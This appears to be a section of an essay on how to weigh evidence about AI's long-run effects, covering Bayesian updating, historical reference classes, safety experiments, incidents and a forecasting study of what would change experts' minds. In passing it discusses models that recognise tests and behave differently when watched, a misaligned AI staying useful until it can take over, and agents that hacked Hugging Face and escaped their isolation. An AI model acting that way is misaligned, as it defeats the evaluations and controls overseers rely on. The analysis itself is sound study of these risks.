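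Suppose someone gives the good and bad views of AI a probability of 25 per cent each and the mixed view 50 per cent. She then learns that a safety method that worked on last year's models has failed on this year's. She thinks the chance of such a failure was 20 per cent if the good view is right, 60 per cent if the bad view is and 40 per cent if the mixed view is.

| View | Before | Chance of the failure | Product | After |
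|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 25% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 12.5% |
| Bad | 25% | 0.6 | 0.15 | 37.5% |
| Mixed | 50% | 0.4 | 0.20 | 50% |

The products add up to 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 gives the last column. The bad and good views were equally probable before the failure, but the bad view is now three times as probable as the good one because the failure was three times as likely on the bad view. The mixed view stays at 50 per cent because the failure was as likely on that view as she had thought it was overall.

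Evidence can still count against the mixed view. If five methods in a row fail independently, she should give the bad view a probability of 79 per cent and the mixed view 21 per cent. If four out of ten methods fail the test, the probability she gives the mixed view should rise to about 72 per cent.

The mixed view can gain support this way only because she said how often she expected failures. Someone who says only that AI will have good and bad effects could accept any number of failures from none to ten. If he thinks all eleven results are equally likely, he gave four failures a probability of 9 per cent, compared with her 25 per cent. So a mixed view is testable only if it specifies how much of each effect to expect, and where. For example, the claim that AI will make well-maintained software safer and old hospital equipment easier to attack could turn out to be wrong.

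All this applies to people who expect a mixture within one future, or across dangers. Someone whose forecast is mixed across outcomes, however, has no third prediction to test. If she is split evenly between the good view and the bad view, the failed safety method should move her to 25 per cent on the good view and 75 per cent on the bad. More evidence should keep pushing her towards one side, unless the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make.

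### Observations that would separate the views

The table lists five things people could watch over the next decade or so. The last column is a rough judgement of how much each would count.

| Observation | If the effects will be good | If they will be bad | If they will be mixed | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do alignment methods still work on far more capable models? | Yes, with small changes | Each generation fails in new ways | They work for ordinary tasks and fail on long, unsupervised ones | Strong if they fail, modest if they work |
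| Does the gap between attackers and defenders grow? | Losses fall as repairs get faster | Losses grow in most fields | Losses fall in some fields and grow in others | Moderate |
| Do institutions correct course after incidents? | The same failure rarely happens twice | Competition wears the new rules away | Sudden harms get a quick response and slow ones don't | Moderate |
| Who receives the gains? | Most people, even as their work loses value | A few owners, or the AI systems themselves | Most people get richer but have less say | Weak |
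| Can people still overrule AI? | Yes, at a bearable cost | It becomes too costly to try | In some countries and not in others | Strong if they can't, weak if they can |

The success and failure of alignment methods can carry very different weight as evidence. Suppose an optimist gives a 90 per cent chance that these methods will go on working until 2030. A pessimist might still give 60 per cent, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst trouble only once AI could win a conflict with people. Success would then be 1.5 times as likely on the optimist's view as on the pessimist's, while failure would be four times as likely on the pessimist's view as on the optimist's. Years of success might therefore persuade pessimists only slowly. This follows from what the pessimists predicted, though optimists may find it unfair.

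Widely shared gains from AI are weak evidence that its long-run effects will be good, because people can get richer while losing control. Kulveit and colleagues would expect incomes to rise in the early stages of gradual disempowerment, and an optimist would expect the same. A collapse in most people's incomes would be more informative.

Human control is harder to observe than income, but people could test it. A government could switch off the AI in one tax office for a week and see whether the staff can still do the work. If such drills get harder every year until no minister dares to authorise one, people have lost some control, even though every system still follows instructions. But some people would welcome a future in which wise AI makes the decisions, and they wouldn't count this loss as harm.

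### Historical reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. To estimate how late a new railway will be, for example, a forecaster can start with how late earlier railways were. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* applies this method to AI that surpasses humans. It records how often past events that the arrival of such AI might resemble ended in extinction, and what share of the available resources the newcomer took over.

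| Past cases | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Cars, drugs and other products | Share with a serious defect | 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

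His estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. He estimates that AI would control between 5 and 60 per cent of human resources. He bases this partly on the share that governments and companies hold today, reasoning that an organisation is a kind of superintelligence compared with one person.

The extinction risk from past inventions has to be estimated from a record with no extinctions in it. Freitas-Groff uses a standard assumption about unknown rates, under which the estimated chance that the next invention causes extinction, after n that did not, is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). This gives 6.25 per cent for a list of seven threatening inventions and 0.6 per cent for a list of eighty, so the estimate depends heavily on which inventions someone counts as threatening. The starting assumption also matters. If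 every rate is assumed to be equally likely, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (n + 2), and the list of seven gives 11 per cent.

Only survivors can study this record, as with Bostrom's urn, but some philosophers think survival is still evidence. John Leslie described a man who faces a firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. The man could never have observed himself dead, but he can reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. I think the example shows that survival is some evidence, but near misses and smaller disasters are better evidence because people survive to count them.

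Forecasters call this kind of argument the outside view, and critics call it "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep choosing a class that suits it. Yudkowsky has complained that people use it to end conversations. Freitas-Groff answers that it should start them, and that comparing classes at least shows what a forecaster must believe to reach a given estimate. People will worry if they think mainly of what humans did to other animals, but not if they think of asteroids.

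He also reports that most of the classes don't support a chance of doom above one half. This is only weak evidence against putting the chance of extinction above 90 per cent, because MIRI argues that superintelligence differs from everything on the list. The classes are stronger evidence against the view that the danger is too speculative to consider. They provide very little evidence about benefits, and even the figures for control are ambiguous, since an AI that managed the world's resources might manage them well.

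### Experiments on current models

The main advantage of experiments over history is that researchers can choose what to test. They can have both sides write down predictions before a new model exists. They can also plant a fault in a model and ask a second team to find it without telling them what it is. If the second team keeps finding such faults as models improve, that is evidence that auditors would also notice a fault nobody planted.

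A model that passes safety tests may still behave differently when the stakes are high. Suppose a trustworthy model passes a test 99 per cent of the time. If an untrustworthy model can't tell the test from real use and passes half the time, each pass multiplies the odds that a model is trustworthy by about 2, and ten independent passes multiply them by more than 900. If the untrustworthy model can recognise tests and passes 95 per cent of them, ten passes multiply the odds by only about 1.5. Evaluators see the same ten passes in both cases, so they first need to establish whether the model can detect that it is being tested.

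Researchers cannot give a model a real chance to take over the world and observe what it does. They can compare how it behaves in tests and in ordinary use, or convince it that a fake opportunity is real, but convincing it gets harder as models get better at spotting fakes. The AI that mitigated ten alignment failures in 2026 worked on systems that people could safely study, and the cyber and biology results also depend on test conditions. Experiments are good evidence about the next model or two, but they become weaker evidence about a superintelligence the more it differs from the systems researchers have studied.

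### Incidents and forecasting records

Incidents happen outside the laboratory, which removes part of that problem. But optimists and pessimists both expect incidents while the technology is new, so a single incident is usually weak evidence for either view. The number of incidents can also mislead. If it doubles while the use of AI quadruples, the average risk per use has halved. Counts also leave out unnoticed incidents, which may matter most.

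How people respond to an AI incident is usually more informative than the incident itself. The sceptics in the study below argue that dangers will become apparent early enough for people to deal with them. If they are right, a serious incident should lead to changes that make the same failure rarer. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led OpenAI to pause some training, but a later model still didn't reliably stay within its limits, so this gives some support to each side. Several years of such cases would be much better evidence than one.

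Another approach is to compare forecasters' records so far. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)* reports that in the Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to AI advances that later happened, while experts gave 24.6 per cent. The superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

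These results favour the experts by a ratio of about 2.5 for a typical advance. But they cover only advances that happened, which favours anyone who expects everything to happen. A forecaster who gave 90 per cent to every proposed advance would have done even better. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were equally accurate. A person can also be right about the speed of AI and wrong about its dangers, so even an excellent record of forecasting benchmarks would be only modest evidence that someone is right about extinction.

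### What would change people's minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what evidence would move the two sides. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would settle the disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

Nine superforecasters and two experts were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other eleven participants were concerned experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read each other's arguments, debated online and held video calls in pairs.

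Over the course of the debate, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of this small change seems to have come from the debate itself, since half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

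The participants disagreed much less when considering a longer period and a longer list of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% |
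| AI causes one of the listed harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| The same, between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| The same, between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The same, at any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The medians don't add up exactly, but they clearly show a surprising level of agreement between the two groups about the long run, and neither group is close to the uniformly good view. They disagree mostly about timing. The concerned participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, but the sceptics expected robotics, a remaining set of difficult tasks and slow adoption to hold AI back after that.

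The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which leaves out a permanent tyranny over a large and productive population. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* objected to the emphasis on extinction, which he thought perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

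The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. A good crux is both uncertain and relevant. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 28 per cent if that happened and lower it to 15.7 per cent if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates must average to her original 20 per cent, because if she expected to become more worried on balance, she should be more worried already.

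This limits how far the sceptics could expect their estimates to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently think there is a 20 per cent chance that they will later raise their estimate to 1 per cent, since that alone would make their present estimate at least 0.2 per cent.

The table shows the median forecasts for six of the questions. Participants gave the forecasts for a "yes", and the researchers calculated those for a "no".

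| By 2030 | Chance of "yes": concerned, sceptics | Concerned: risk if yes, if no | Sceptics: risk if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1%, 0.02% |
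| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 18% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a short list of famous mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.1% |
| The United States requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80%, 10% | 21%, 21% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

Each side would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. If alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group's forecast would fall to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic's would not change. This is probably because participants assume that people they trust would change their minds only for good reasons. After that, the sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power, and the concerned group about war between major powers and progress in alignment.

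The groups disagreed most about whether the United States would require testing, but the answer would not change the median participant's view in either group. People can therefore disagree strongly about a prediction that has no bearing on their main disagreement.

The question about METR brought the sides closer together than any other, but only slightly. In a typical pair, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2 per cent and the concerned participant at 22.9 per cent. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the gap would grow from 22.7 points to about 30, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If it didn't find them, the gap would shrink to about 19. On average, the answer would remove about 5 per cent of the disagreement, mostly because the concerned participant would become less worried after years without such a finding.

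The participants sometimes disagreed about whether a result would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Ten said that a year before 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. Rapid growth may therefore not persuade anyone that the optimists were right.

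Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between sceptics and concerned participants to different habits of thought. Sceptics tended to say that many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die, while concerned participants tended to say that many things would have to go right for people to survive. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, and the concerned group distrusted comparisons with ordinary technologies. The sample was tiny, and nobody knows whether people update their forecasts as they say they will. One reason for doubt is that many concerned participants had expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but some then changed them because of political attention to AI.

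### The questions by October 2026

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, so events so far could have produced a "yes" but hardly ever a "no".

The mathematical question is the closest to a clear answer. Its list includes the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, so it will resolve as "yes" if OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem stands and a panel agrees that AI supplied the key steps. The sceptics had thought a "yes" twice as likely as the concerned group did. The result would be one of AI's most impressive achievements, but by the participants' own account it should barely change their estimates of the risk.

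The answer to the question about disabling an AI system is open to argument. The question counts unprompted hacking as a form of power-seeking, and OpenAI contained its agents after they attacked Hugging Face. A strict judge could object that OpenAI restricted the agents without trying to disable the underlying model, and that the hacking was not unprompted because OpenAI had set them a hacking test. If the answer is "yes", the concerned group, which put the probability at 30 per cent, made a better forecast than the sceptics, who put it at 5 per cent. But the median sceptic would still put the risk of catastrophe at only 0.2 per cent.

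METR found that agents in the same attack got round their isolation and worked together. This doesn't establish that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild, so the METR question remains open. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Donald Trump and six technology companies had signed an accord on AI safety. The accord is voluntary, so the United States did not meet the condition about testing by signing it.

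Neither side's trusted peers seem to have changed their minds. In the Institute's 2026 panel, the median superforecaster gave a 2.4 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Extinction must be less likely than that, so superforecasters still seem to put it well below 5 per cent. The five alignment researchers include Nate Soares, who still expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, and Paul Christiano, who gave no sign of being less worried in his September 2026 warning.

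### Effects that reverse, and a future that happens once

Even clear evidence about AI's effects over the next decade may mislead people about the long run. Manufacturers began replacing poisonous refrigerants with chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s, and the change seemed an improvement for forty years. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut their use. Harms can also be temporary. Britain's early industrial workers were poorly paid, but their wages eventually rose.

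AI could mislead people for longer, because a misaligned system might have a reason to be useful until it no longer needed to be. MIRI expects a capable misaligned system to do this. Good results would then be almost as likely if the pessimists were right as if they were wrong, and a pessimist could explain them away for as long as they lasted. Pessimists who want a testable view should say in advance which results would persuade them, and by what date. The concerned participants in the 2023 study did that, and most of their answers can be checked in 2030.

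Only one future will happen, so nobody can check a forecast of the whole outcome against many cases, as people do with weather forecasts. If AI turns out well, that will favour a forecaster who gave a good outcome a 90 per cent chance over one who gave it 50 per cent, but only by a ratio of 1.8, so both could reasonably say they had been right.

People living in 2200 will know how their world turned out, but they will still have to estimate what it would have been like without AI. Comparing countries that adopt AI early with countries that adopt it late could help estimate AI's effects on pay, health or policing, but this method can't be used for extinction or a regime that rules the whole world, because no unaffected country would be left for comparison.
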